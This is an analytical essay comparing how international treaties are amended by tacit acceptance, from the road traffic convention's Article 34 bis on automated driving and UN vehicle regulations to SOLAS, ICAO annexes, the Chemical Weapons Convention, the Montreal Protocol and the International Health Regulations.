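WP.1 began work on more advanced automation before the Article 8 amendment had passed. In March 2015, six months before the objection window closed, its secretariat told WP.29 that the next session would discuss how to go further in allowing automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Driving*. Belgium and Sweden proposed another change to Article 8 in July, but WP.1 did not adopt a new amendment until September 2020.

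The papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs show roughly how WP.1 spent its time. In 2017 it had a draft common understanding of how the 1949 and 1968 conventions applied to automated driving. In early 2018 governments were discussing what drivers may do while a system is driving, and whether a person could drive a vehicle from outside it. A draft of a non-binding resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles appeared in January 2018, and WP.1 adopted the resolution that September.

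The final wording went through quickly, so governments seem to have spent most of the five years deciding whether and how to change the treaty. Eight of them submitted a revised text in July 2020 (UNECE, *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic*, 2020). Its only correction replaced "ininterrompue" (uninterrupted) with "prolongée" (prolonged) in the French definition of an automated driving system. WP.1 adopted the text unchanged in September. The parties received the amendment nearly four months later, because the secretariat waited for French and Russian versions of the session report before forwarding it.

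Article 34 bis took seven years and four months from the March 2015 announcement to its entry into force on 14 July 2022. The objection window and six-month wait under Article 49 made up about a fifth of that time. Without them, the article would still have taken almost six years.

Under the new article's legal fiction, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with the rules for its design and operation. When the system is off, the vehicle needs a driver. Article 1 now defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" on a sustained basis. Dynamic control means all the real-time work of moving the vehicle, including steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. A system that only keeps a car in its lane does not do all of this, and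 paragraph 5 bis of Article 8 still covers it.

The convention relies on other law for the rules that the system must meet. The design must comply with national technical regulations and any international vehicle rules that the state has accepted, and the operation must comply with national law. The treaty therefore contains no test that an automated car must pass and no threshold that could go out of date. If the vehicle rules change, the condition in Article 34 bis changes with them, without an amendment to the convention.

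The article also applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. If Belgium allows a driverless lorry on its roads, Luxembourg does not have to let the lorry drive itself there, or stop it from doing so. According to the explanatory memorandum, no party has to accept automated driving systems, or act against them, "merely because another party allows them". The lorry's owner therefore has to satisfy each country in turn, which is a modest result for a treaty meant to ease traffic across borders.

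The territorial limit probably explains why no party rejected the article. A government that dislikes driverless cars loses nothing by staying silent, because it can still ban them. This makes the case weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. Article 34 bis removed an obstacle for states that wanted to allow automated driving. A binding AI safety standard would oblige states to impose requirements on developers, and states that would prefer not to do so would lose more by staying silent.

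### Who disagreed, and who had already moved

Germany abstained when WP.1 adopted Article 34 bis, although it had sponsored the Article 8 amendment six years earlier. The UNECE session report gives no reason. Finland was one of the eight governments that submitted the July text. It did not sign the final memorandum, which seven governments signed, but it accepted the amendment in writing the following year.

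Some governments thought the treaty already allowed automated vehicles. The Department for Transport argued in its memorandum to Parliament that the 1949 and 1968 conventions were both flexible enough to allow them, and called the amendment "merely clarificatory" for Britain. On this view, Article 34 bis confirmed an interpretation that states could have adopted without it.

Others feared that the amendment would do harm. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, hosted a focus group on AI for automated driving. The group's chair spoke to WP.1 about the proposal at the session that adopted it. By May 2022, two months before the article took effect, the group had argued in a report that the article could lead to undesirable outcomes and would influence what people expect of automated vehicles. OICA's representative replied that car makers took a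 different view, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022). The ITU expert then clarified that the interpretation was that of the group's participants, not an ITU position. The objection window had closed four months earlier, so the criticism could no longer stop the amendment.

There was also disagreement over whether to write a separate treaty. WP.1 wanted a group of experts to draft a new legal instrument on automated vehicles in traffic. In early 2020, UNECE's transport committee, which supervises WP.1, declined to approve the group and sent back the group's proposed terms of reference. WP.1 adopted revised terms at the same session as Article 34 bis, while Canada and the United States said no new convention was necessary. The group was formed and was still meeting in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New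 Legal Instrument* (2025). By then Article 34 bis had been in force for more than three years.

Several countries regulated automated driving before Article 34 bis took effect. Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 so that drivers could hand over control to automated systems. In July 2021, a year before the amendment took effect, Germany brought into force a law on driverless vehicles in defined areas, though it could have expected the amendment to pass. The Department for Transport told Parliament in October 2021 that Britain was already regulating automated driving in line with the amendment and needed no new legislation to comply. For these countries, the amendment provided a treaty basis for decisions they had already made at home.

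### The same change under an older treaty

The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic also requires every vehicle to have a driver. The 1968 convention replaces it between states that belong to both, but the 1949 convention still has 103 parties, more than the 1968 convention. The two have different amendment procedures, so they are useful to compare.

In October 2015 UNECE forwarded a proposal to amend Articles 8 and 22 of the 1949 convention, and the Secretary-General circulated it on 3 November, according to the United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015). Austria, Belgium, France and Italy sponsored it. They had also sponsored the Article 8 amendment to the 1968 convention, together with Germany, which is not a party to the 1949 convention. Also on 3 November, the Secretary-General circulated a Belgian proposal on registration numbers, the counterpart of a one-sentence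 change Belgium had already proposed for the 1968 convention.

Article 31 of the 1949 convention governs both proposals, and the United Nations' *Proposal of amendments to paragraph 1 of annex 3* (2015) reproduces it in full. The Secretary-General asks each party to reply within four months whether it favours accepting the amendment, favours rejecting it or wants a conference. If two-thirds of the parties reply that they favour acceptance, the Secretary-General notifies everyone, and ninety days later the amendment binds every party that has not objected. A party's silence therefore counts as consent only after the two-thirds threshold has been met.

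On paper this procedure is much faster than Article 49, taking about seven months (four months plus ninety days) rather than eighteen. But neither proposal of November 2015 has passed. The United Nations status page lists both, and a second notice for each from March 2016, but no acceptance of either. Proposals by Austria in 1962 and France in 1964 also failed, because they did not meet the conditions of Article 31. The page lists no amendment that has taken effect since the treaty entered into force in 1952.

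| Proposal | 1968 convention | 1949 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's control of the vehicle | Circulated September 2014, in force March 2016 | Circulated November 2015, no acceptance listed |
| Registration numbers | Circulated March 2015, in force September 2016 | Circulated November 2015, no acceptance listed |

Seven of the 1949 convention's 103 parties joined after November 2015, so it had about 96 when the proposals to amend it went out, and each proposal needed 64 written acceptances. Belgium's change to the 1968 convention drew one written acceptance on record and passed anyway. The 1949 proposals are some evidence that requiring written acceptance doesn't lead more governments to write, at least when the subject is minor and the deadline is four months away.

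The comparison is imperfect. States in both treaties had less reason to care about the older one, because the 1968 text already governed their dealings with each other. The Department for Transport noted in 2021 that parties to the 1949 convention had not pressed for a change. Lack of demand may therefore explain the failure to amend the 1949 control rule as well as the procedure does. It explains less about registration numbers, since there is no sign that governments were eager for that change under the 1968 convention either.

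The failure also did little damage. The United States is still bound by the unamended 1949 text, yet Waymo's driverless cars operate in San Francisco. A government that wants to allow something a treaty seems to forbid can usually find a reading that permits it. An outdated safety standard causes a different problem, because a company can comply with it fully while new risks go unregulated.

Article 31 also lets a conference that adopts an amendment to the main text decide, by a two-thirds vote, that the change is essential. A state that refuses an essential amendment and has not accepted it within twelve months of its entry into force ceases to be a party. Venezuela joined with a reservation under which no amendment takes effect for it until it has met its own constitutional requirements.

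### The 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations

The road traffic conventions govern how people use vehicles, while a 1958 agreement, also under UNECE, covers vehicle construction. Its parties write separate UN Regulations on items such as brakes, lamps and motorcycle helmets. A government that applies a regulation recognises approvals other parties have granted under it, so manufacturers do not have to repeat the tests in every country. The United Nations status page lists 60 parties.

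A new regulation starts as a draft in one of WP.29's specialist groups. The parties then vote on it in an Administrative Committee, though often not all of them attend. When the committee voted in 2022 on changes to Regulation 162, 39 of the 56 parties applying it were present, of which 37 voted in favour and two abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. After the vote, the Secretary-General notifies all the parties, who have six months to disagree. The regulation is adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do.

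Thirteen objections from the 60 parties are enough to stop a regulation, compared with thirty-one of 91 under the road traffic convention. The lower threshold makes blocking easier, but the committee votes first, so a text with thirteen determined opponents would probably have run into trouble there. The one-fifth threshold is based on the number of parties at the time of notification, so a state that joins during the objection window cannot change it.

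A party can refuse a regulation by declaring that it disagrees, which counts towards the fifth, or by agreeing to the regulation but giving notice that it will not begin applying it. Either way, the regulation does not enter into force for that party, while parties that stay silent have to apply it. The second option, which the road traffic convention lacks, lets a government that has no use for a regulation stay out of it without obstructing the others.

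Amendments to an existing regulation also take six months, and only the parties that apply the regulation can object. Under the agreement's older text a single objection blocked a change, but it no longer does. Parties were notified of a change to the rules on motorcycle helmets on 10 July 2024. None of the parties concerned disagreed, and it bound all of them on 10 January 2025, as the United Nations (2025) announced ten days later. An earlier helmet change, notified on 22 December 2021, became binding on 22 June 2022. The Secretary-General confirmed this a month later (United Nations, 2022), so a government that relied on the confirmation would have learned of its new duty late.

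### Regulation 157 and automated lane keeping

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 157 in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's attention. These systems are at Level 3 on the five-level scale engineers use for automation, which means the driver may stop driving but has to take over when prompted. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to step in, at least within a limited area, and at Level 5 the vehicle drives itself everywhere.

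The first version allowed the system only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic. In practice, this limited the system to motorway traffic jams. When the system prompts the driver to take over, the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop itself. It must also carry a data recorder.

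In late 2021 WP.29 extended the regulation to lorries, buses and coaches. The amendment required sensors that cover the whole length of a lorry and its trailer, and took account of the weaker brakes of heavy vehicles. It was due to take effect in June 2022 in the 54 countries that applied the regulation, according to Prime Mover, an Australian trucking magazine. In June 2022 WP.29 voted for the regulation's third version in two years, which raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes from January 2023.

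The Department for Transport described Article 34 bis as the first binding international law on automated vehicles, but Regulation 157 had already been in force for nine months by then. The road traffic convention did not prevent this, because a car using lane keeping still has a driver, and the Article 8 amendment accepts systems that meet international vehicle regulations. By referring to those regulations, the parties allowed the convention, which is slow to change, to keep up with a treaty that changes faster.

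### The 2026 rules for fully driverless cars

Regulation 157 does not cover driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts that do. One is a draft regulation under the 1958 agreement, provisionally numbered 185. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China, none of which has joined the 1958 agreement. The 1998 agreement has no rule that makes silence binding, and each government has to bring the technical regulation into national law itself. The US and Chinese endorsements reported in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) are therefore political support and do not commit either country to a date.

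Preparing the rules on automated driving systems took about a decade, including two years of intensive drafting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafts still had unresolved passages in square brackets in March 2026, three months before the vote.

Both texts require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. It must also present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After sale, it must monitor how the vehicles perform on the road and report the results. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely on these duties more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs'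 *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A duty to show that the system is safe should help the rules last, because a fixed test, such as detecting a pedestrian at forty metres, would become outdated as sensors improve. However, authorities in different countries may judge the same evidence differently, and a manufacturer needs them to agree for one approval to be valid everywhere. Governments are writing a guidance and interpretation document alongside the rules, which may narrow these differences.

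News reports gave conflicting dates for when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month away, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date is right for Regulation 185, which falls under the 1958 agreement. The Secretary-General notified the parties on 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026), so their six months to object end on 30 January 2027. In early December 2026 the regulation is still a draft, and thirteen objections could stop it.

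Governments also had to revise many older regulations, which were written for vehicles with a driver's seat, a steering wheel and pedals. In June, WP.29 amended about ninety of them to cover vehicles without driver controls as well. The parties to the road traffic convention, by contrast, have made six packages of amendments since 1992.

| Change | Text agreed | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
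| Article 8 amendment | Spring 2014 | March 2016 | About 2 years |
| Article 34 bis | September 2020 | July 2022 | 22 months |
| Regulation 157 | June 2020 | January 2021 | 7 months |
| Regulation 157, heavy vehicles | Late 2021 | June 2022 | About 7 months |
| Regulation 157, higher speeds | June 2022 | January 2023 | 7 months |
| Regulation 185 | June 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | 7 months |

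Once a text is ready, the 1958 agreement's procedure takes about a third as long as Article 49's, but preparing the driverless rules took about a decade.

Regulators had time to write the rules because early predictions of widespread automated driving did not come true. The Star's *UN* (2024) reported that François Guichard, secretary of the WP.29 group on automated vehicles, said settling the rules first was in line with earlier advances in motoring. He gave the example of electric cars, whose regulations were ready before the cars reached the market. Rules for frontier AI have no such head start, because developers already sell the models that the rules would cover.

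The driverless rules will also keep changing. At the group's meeting in May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question until July, after the vote. Such a delay does little harm when an amendment can follow in seven months. The drafting team has asked for three more years to continue its work, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

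## How fast do other opt-out treaties change their rules?

A change to the road traffic convention took effect eighteen months after governments circulated it, if they stayed silent. Several other technical treaties also count silence as consent, but they set different time limits for objecting and give states that disagree different ways to opt out. Ship safety is the clearest test of whether the rule itself makes a difference, because governments amended one convention by explicit acceptance and its successor largely by tacit acceptance.

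### Ship safety before and after 1974

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships. Governments negotiate it at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under the 1960 version, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee recommended an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and the IMO Assembly then adopted it by the same majority. Twelve months after two-thirds of the parties had accepted the amendment, it bound every party that had not declared its refusal.

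Under this clause, as under the 1949 road traffic convention, silence counted as acceptance only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted in writing. The outcome was also the same. Governments adopted seven sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, a page in an online law library for shipping. Governments had about fourteen years to accept the oldest set before a new convention replaced the 1960 one in May 1980.

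The new convention, SOLAS 1974, instead treats silence as acceptance for amendments to nearly all of its technical annex. Under Article VIII, reproduced in full in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, IMO's Secretary-General circulates a proposal at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties may take part in that meeting, whether or not they belong to IMO. The committee adopts the text by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, as long as at least a third of all parties are present. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, unless the same majority chooses a different period of at least one year. Six months later it binds every party that has not objected. The treaty therefore requires at least eighteen months between adoption and entry into force, or thirty if the committee does not choose a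 different period.

The amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Article 49 of the road traffic convention counts only the number of states. Because a few states register a large share of the world's ships, a small group could block a rule that most parties want.

A party that objects to a SOLAS amendment stays in the treaty under the old rule, but other parties no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. France called this contrary to international law and entered a reservation against it. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still recognise its certificates. Panama did not have to apply one rule from the 1994 amendments until January 1997, a year after it took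 effect elsewhere. Neither Article 49 nor the matching procedure for road signs allows such an exemption, though one would have suited the Netherlands in 2025.

For example, the committee adopted changes to the code on life-saving appliances on 20 May 2011 and set 1 July 2012 as the date they would count as accepted. They took effect on 1 January 2013, nineteen months after adoption (UK government treaty series, 2020).

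Governments can reach the eighteen-month minimum when they want to. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The committee adopted new rules for ferries of this type in April 1988, and they took effect eighteen months later, on 22 October 1989.

i-law lists 58 sets of amendments from 1981 to 2018, some of them parts of a single package, and gives a date of entry into force for every one. It notes a single objection, which the United Kingdom sent in December 1993 to rules on ship construction.

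The subject, the organisation and many of the governments stayed the same after the switch. The pace of adoption did not change much, going from about one set a year between 1966 and 1973 to about one and a half a year afterwards. The main difference was that none of the seven earlier sets took effect, while all of the 58 later ones did.

Other causes may have contributed. As more states joined the 1960 convention, more acceptances were needed to reach two-thirds. After 1974, governments had little reason to accept amendments to a convention they were about to replace. But the sets of amendments from the 1960s had already waited between five and eight years by then, so the coming replacement cannot explain their delay.

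SOLAS 1974 offers a second comparison, because changes to its articles and to the annex's first chapter, on surveys and certificates, still need explicit acceptance. The committee adopted technical amendments in October 1988, and they took effect on 29 April 1990. In November 1988 a conference adopted a protocol that reorganised surveys and certificates. States had to ratify the protocol, and it entered into force in February 2000.

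### Why IMO now waits longer than it has to

IMO has since chosen to update SOLAS more slowly than the treaty allows. In 2014 its Maritime Safety Committee reinstated a four-year cycle for amendments, first agreed in 1991, according to IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). Shipyards and national authorities presumably prefer one large change to many small ones. The next date for amendments to enter into force is 1 January 2028, barring exceptional circumstances, according to the industry guide *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025).

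The cycle can more than double the time amendments need to take effect. Sets adopted in May 2016, November 2016, June 2017 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, forty-three months after the first was adopted and nineteen months after the last. In June 2025 the committee adopted safer arrangements for pilots boarding ships, which take effect in January 2028. It has encouraged governments to apply them early, according to IMO's *Voluntary Early Implementation of the Amendments to SOLAS Regulation V/23* (2025).

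An amendment that just misses one entry-into-force date can wait years for the next. The committee planned to consider adopting an amendment in December 2026 that would give coastal states free access to ship-tracking data. Amendments take at least eighteen months to enter into force after adoption, so this one would miss the January 2028 date and would ordinarily wait until January 2032.

The committee makes exceptions to the cycle. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026) includes changes from November 2022 that took effect in July 2024 and others from June 2023 that took effect in January 2026, both dates outside the cycle.

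Unless an amendment expressly provides otherwise, new rules on a ship's structure apply only to ships whose construction starts on or after the date the amendment enters into force, so older ships may never have to meet them.

### Aviation standards

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs international civil aviation. Its annexes contain technical standards on matters from pilot licences to aircraft noise. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a smaller body of states that the parties elect, adopts these annexes.

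Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the Council adopts or amends an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change then goes to all the parties and takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of the parties register their disapproval. With 193 parties, 97 would have to object, which makes blocking a change far harder than under SOLAS or the road traffic convention.

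A single state can refuse a standard for itself more easily. Article 38 lets a state depart from any standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a departure necessary, as long as it notifies ICAO of the difference. A state that does not change its own rules to match an amendment must give notice within sixty days of the amendment's adoption. ICAO then informs the other parties. Under Article 33, states have to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the rules behind them meet the minimum standards, so other states may turn away the airlines of a state that departs from a standard.

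The process can be quick. The Council adopted Annex 19, on safety management, on 25 February 2013. It became effective on 15 July, and states had to apply it from 14 November, less than nine months after the vote.

The main text of the Chicago Convention changes only by ratification, and far more slowly. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In May 1984, ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took effect in October 1998, more than fourteen years later. Many lawyers thought that customary law already forbade such attacks, so governments may have seen little need to hurry.

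### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Two other treaties have quick procedures that do not allow opt-outs. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the toxic chemicals and ingredients subject to declaration and inspection. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for making technical and administrative changes to this annex. A party sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention. The organisation's 41-state Executive Council then has ninety days to make a recommendation.

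If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another ninety days, the change passes. It binds every party 180 days after the organisation announces the approval. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the parties, which tries to agree by consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. An objector can therefore delay the change and force a debate, but the new rule still binds it if it loses.

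The parties first changed the chemicals annex in 2019, twenty-two years after the convention took effect. In March 2018 attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent, which the annex did not list, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed that October to add two families of such agents, and the Council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia, whose competing proposal the Council had not recommended, objected. The conference adopted the three countries' proposal and a revised Russian one on 27 November 2019, and both took effect on 7 June 2020. Without the objection, the three countries' proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, some eight months earlier.

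The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2, a meeting of the parties can "adjust" the timetable for cutting substances that the protocol already controls, with no period for objections afterward. Proposals go out six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide for most substances, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision takes effect for every party six months after the depositary circulates it. A party that cannot accept the result has to leave the protocol, which takes a year.

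On 21 September 2007, the parties agreed to end most uses of hydrochlorofluorocarbons ten years earlier than planned. These chemicals had replaced more harmful ones in refrigerators and foam. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008.

The parties need an amendment to control a new substance, and states have to ratify it. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties adjusted the protocol to end production of the original chlorofluorocarbons by 2000, instead of halving it, and amended the protocol to cover further chemicals. The adjustment bound all the parties on 7 March 1991. The amendment entered into force seventeen months later, on 10 August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

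### The procedures compared

The International Health Regulations, which require states to report and respond to disease outbreaks, come closest to a pure opt-out. The World Health Assembly, made up of all World Health Organization members, adopts amendments. Each state then has ten months from the official notice to reject them or enter a reservation. An amendment binds the remaining states no matter how many reject it. The June 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025 for most states, but not for those that had rejected them, including the United States.

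| Treaty and procedure | Objection window | What stops the change for everyone | Position of an objector | One change, from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic convention, Article 49 | 12 months | A third of the parties | Stays under the old rule | Automated driving: September 2020 to July 2022 (22 months) |
| SOLAS 1974, technical annex | 2 years by default, at least 1 | More than a third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Stays under the old rule, but others may disregard its certificates on that point | Life-saving appliances: May 2011 to January 2013 (19 months) |
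| Chicago Convention, annexes | Usually 3 months or more | A majority of the parties | May depart from the standard after giving notice | Safety management: February to November 2013 (9 months) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes to annexes | 90 days | One objection sends it to the conference, which can reject it | Bound if the conference approves | Nerve agents: November 2019 to June 2020 (6 months) |
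| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | None | Nothing after adoption | Bound unless it leaves the protocol | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons: September 2007 to May 2008 (8 months) |
| International Health Regulations | 10 months | Nothing after adoption | Stays under the old rule | Outbreak rules: June 2024 to September 2025 (nearly 16 months) |

The two procedures without an opt-out were the fastest in these examples. Governments accepted them for narrow subjects, a list of chemicals and a timetable for cuts they had already agreed to make. Under these procedures, governments can also object earlier, at the meeting that adopts the change. They can delay a change at that stage, as IMO's members did in October 2025 when they postponed a vote on shipping emissions by a year.

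The table leaves out the time spent writing the texts. The nerve agent rules took effect only six months after adoption, but twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack. The *Herald* rules, which had the longer procedure, took effect thirty-one months after the disaster.

### Does the procedure cause the changes?

Treaties with easy amendment rules might change often because the rules are easy, or because states choose such rules for treaties they expect to change. A survey of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, all binding agreements among three or more states, gives some evidence on both explanations. The researchers read each treaty and found amendment rules in 335, just under half. Many treaties have separate rules for the main text and the annexes, so the researchers counted 491 procedures.

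The researchers recorded how the parties adopt an amendment, what brings it into force and whom it then binds. They found 52 combinations of these rules, which they reduced to four types:

- Every party must consent before an amendment binds anyone. About a third of the procedures work this way, and treaties that have them had 0.87 amendments on average.
- Every party can veto adoption, but after adoption the amendment can go ahead without those that stay out. This type made up 20% of procedures, with an average of 0.62 amendments per treaty.
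- A majority can adopt an amendment, and unwilling parties can stay out of it. This was the most common type, at 39%, and the most used, with 2.75 amendments per treaty.
- A majority decision binds everyone, or makes those that refuse it leave. Only 6% of procedures were of this type, and their treaties had 1.40 amendments on average.

Treaties with no amendment rules had 0.10 amendments on average, against 1.42 for all treaties that had them.

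The figure of 2.75 does not measure tacit acceptance alone, because the survey grouped treaties where a state must object to stay out with treaties where a state can stay out by not ratifying. Its main example of majority adoption is the UN climate convention, under which an amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the parties accept it and binds only the parties that accepted it. The survey therefore supports the narrower claim that parties amend a treaty more often when no single state can veto a change and no state has to accept it.

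Even that link may not be causal. More than half of the procedures that apply only to annexes are of the third type, and annexes hold the quotas, lists and technical limits that go out of date soonest. Treaties of this type also have a median of 38 parties, compared with 8 where every party must consent. More members can propose more changes, and a larger group has more reason to avoid vetoes. Treaties with one dominant member more often keep the veto. Age is a less likely explanation, because the median date of signature is 1993 or 1994 for all four types.

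Selection also seems to explain part of the gap between treaties with and without amendment rules. Among treaties amended at least once, those with rules averaged 5.58 amendments and those without averaged 2.33. Together with the overall averages, these figures imply that parties had amended about 25% of the treaties with rules and about 4% of those without. Much of the fourteen-fold difference therefore comes from treaties that were never amended, many of which may not have needed amending.

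Comparisons within one treaty avoid some of these problems. At a 1990 meeting in London, governments adopted one text by binding decision and made another subject to ratification. SOLAS in 1988 and the aviation convention in the 1980s allow similar comparisons. In all three cases, the text that needed ratification took longer, but it also dealt with a different and often weightier matter. Governments had reserved the slower procedure for such changes.

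The Stockholm Convention of 2001, on long-lived toxic chemicals, allows a closer comparison of opt-out and opt-in rules because both apply to the same amendments. When the parties add a substance to its lists, the addition normally binds every party that does not object within a year. However, a state may declare on joining that additions will bind it only if it ratifies them, as Australia, China and India did. According to the survey, Australia had accepted none of twenty new substances, India eight and China eleven. A state that had not made the declaration would have had to refuse each substance in writing to avoid being bound by all twenty. States that made the declaration were probably more reluctant to begin with, so the difference between the two groups is not all due to the rule.

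As with the road traffic convention, the amendment procedure matters most after adoption. Seven sets of SOLAS amendments, for example, were adopted but never entered into force. The procedure has much less influence on how many amendments governments adopt. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure can finish in about a year, but the parties did not change the annex on chemicals for twenty-two years.

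### Why autonomous ships got a voluntary code first

Shipping has recently faced the same problem as road traffic. Most IMO treaties assume that a ship has a crew on board, and companies are now testing ships without one. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted a code for cargo ships controlled by computers or people on shore. The committee made the code voluntary, with effect from 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It could instead have used SOLAS's tacit acceptance procedure, which had already brought several new chapters into force.

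IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code, start developing a binding version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030 as part of a new SOLAS chapter, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. At the same session the committee introduced rules for a new ship communication system, which it expects to take effect on 1 January 2028. The code could probably have taken effect on the same date if it had been binding from the start, so starting with a voluntary version delays binding rules by about four years.

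IMO's stated reason is that governments can test the code before it binds them. Petrig (2022), in *Unconventional Law for Unconventional Ships*, contrasts autonomous ships with the shipping container, which has hardly changed since the 1950s. An autonomous ship depends on several technologies, some of them unfinished, so regulators find it hard to tell what they are regulating, which makes testing first attractive. She also points out that autonomous ships affect almost every IMO treaty in some way. A new SOLAS chapter could not settle all the questions this raises, however quickly it took effect.

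The text also has unresolved problems. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) found that an advanced draft defines autonomous ships as ones that systems can control without human help, yet requires human oversight and control. It is also unclear whether the control centre on shore may run without people. And the UN's law of the sea convention defines marine pollution as something humans cause, so it is unclear whether a spill resulting from a computer's decision would count. Friedman argues that IMO has to consider such issues before it makes the code mandatory.

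IMO has often issued a code as a recommendation and later made it binding. It issued its dangerous goods code in 1965 and made it binding in 2004. Its safety management code began as a recommendation in 1993 and became binding through a new SOLAS chapter in July 1998. Petrig argues that such recommendations can have nearly the force of a treaty, because members usually adopt them by consensus and insurers may refuse cover to ships that ignore them. A binding treaty can also mention a voluntary standard in a footnote, and IMO's staff can update the footnote without an amendment.

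A government that wants looser rules can ignore a voluntary code. For ships without crews, this danger is limited for now because few exist, and a coastal state can consider whether a ship meets the code before admitting it to its waters.

The four-year cycle may be another reason for caution, though IMO does not mention it. The committee can revise a voluntary code at any session, but once the code is part of SOLAS, a fault found in 2031 would ordinarily stay in the binding text until January 2036. The UN's vehicle regulators adopted binding rules for driverless cars a month after IMO chose a voluntary code for ships, and they can correct a regulation in about seven months.

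## Do states get a real chance to object?

An opt-out procedure counts a government's silence as agreement. When the period for objecting to the article on driverless cars ended in January 2022, the road traffic convention had about 85 parties. Four had replied to the Secretary-General, and the article became binding on every party. Defenders of the procedure call this consent, but critics say the some eighty governments that stayed silent may simply not have read the proposal.

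### The argument from consent

Defenders of the procedure argue that each party agreed to Article 49 when it joined. The Secretary-General sends every proposal to the parties, and any party can reject one by letter. A party that dislikes the whole arrangement can leave the convention. Defenders therefore see a government's silence as a choice.

The record supports the view that states have a real chance to object to the amendment procedure when they join. About twenty states excluded Article 52, on disputes, when they joined, but none excluded Article 49, which sets out the amendment procedure. Governments evidently read the closing articles and objected to the one they minded. More than forty of the present parties joined after the Secretary-General had circulated the first package of amendments in 1992, so they could see how the procedure worked.

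Critics answer that agreeing to a procedure is much weaker than agreeing to whatever it produces. The Netherlands shows how weak agreement to a procedure can be. Under Dutch law, the government may submit a treaty for silent approval, which parliament gives unless enough members ask for a vote. The government submitted the road traffic convention this way in 2007, and members had until 13 October to ask for a vote, according to the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2007). The Netherlands joined on 8 November, too soon for a bill to have passed both chambers, so Dutch consent to Article 49 seems to have rested on silence as well. Defenders could reply that thirty of the 150 members of the lower house, or fifteen of the 75 senators, were enough to force a vote.

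A state's chance to object depends mostly on whether its government notices a proposed amendment and can refuse it in time. The right to leave the convention adds little, because a state that left would lose everything else the convention provides.

### Replies come at the last moment

The United Nations status page gives dates for fourteen replies to amendments of the road traffic convention.

| Package | Window closed | Replies, with days left |
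|---|---|---|
| Poland's traffic rules | 3 March 1993 | Denmark, Finland and Norway (5), Germany (1), Sweden (0) |
| Russia's package | 28 September 2005 | Finland (0) |
| Article 8, on driver control | 23 September 2015 | Finland and Switzerland (6) |
| Article 34 bis, on automated driving | 14 January 2022 | Finland (57), Switzerland (30), United Kingdom (3), Netherlands (1) |
| Italy's package on lamps | 9 August 2024 | Finland (18), Netherlands (15) |

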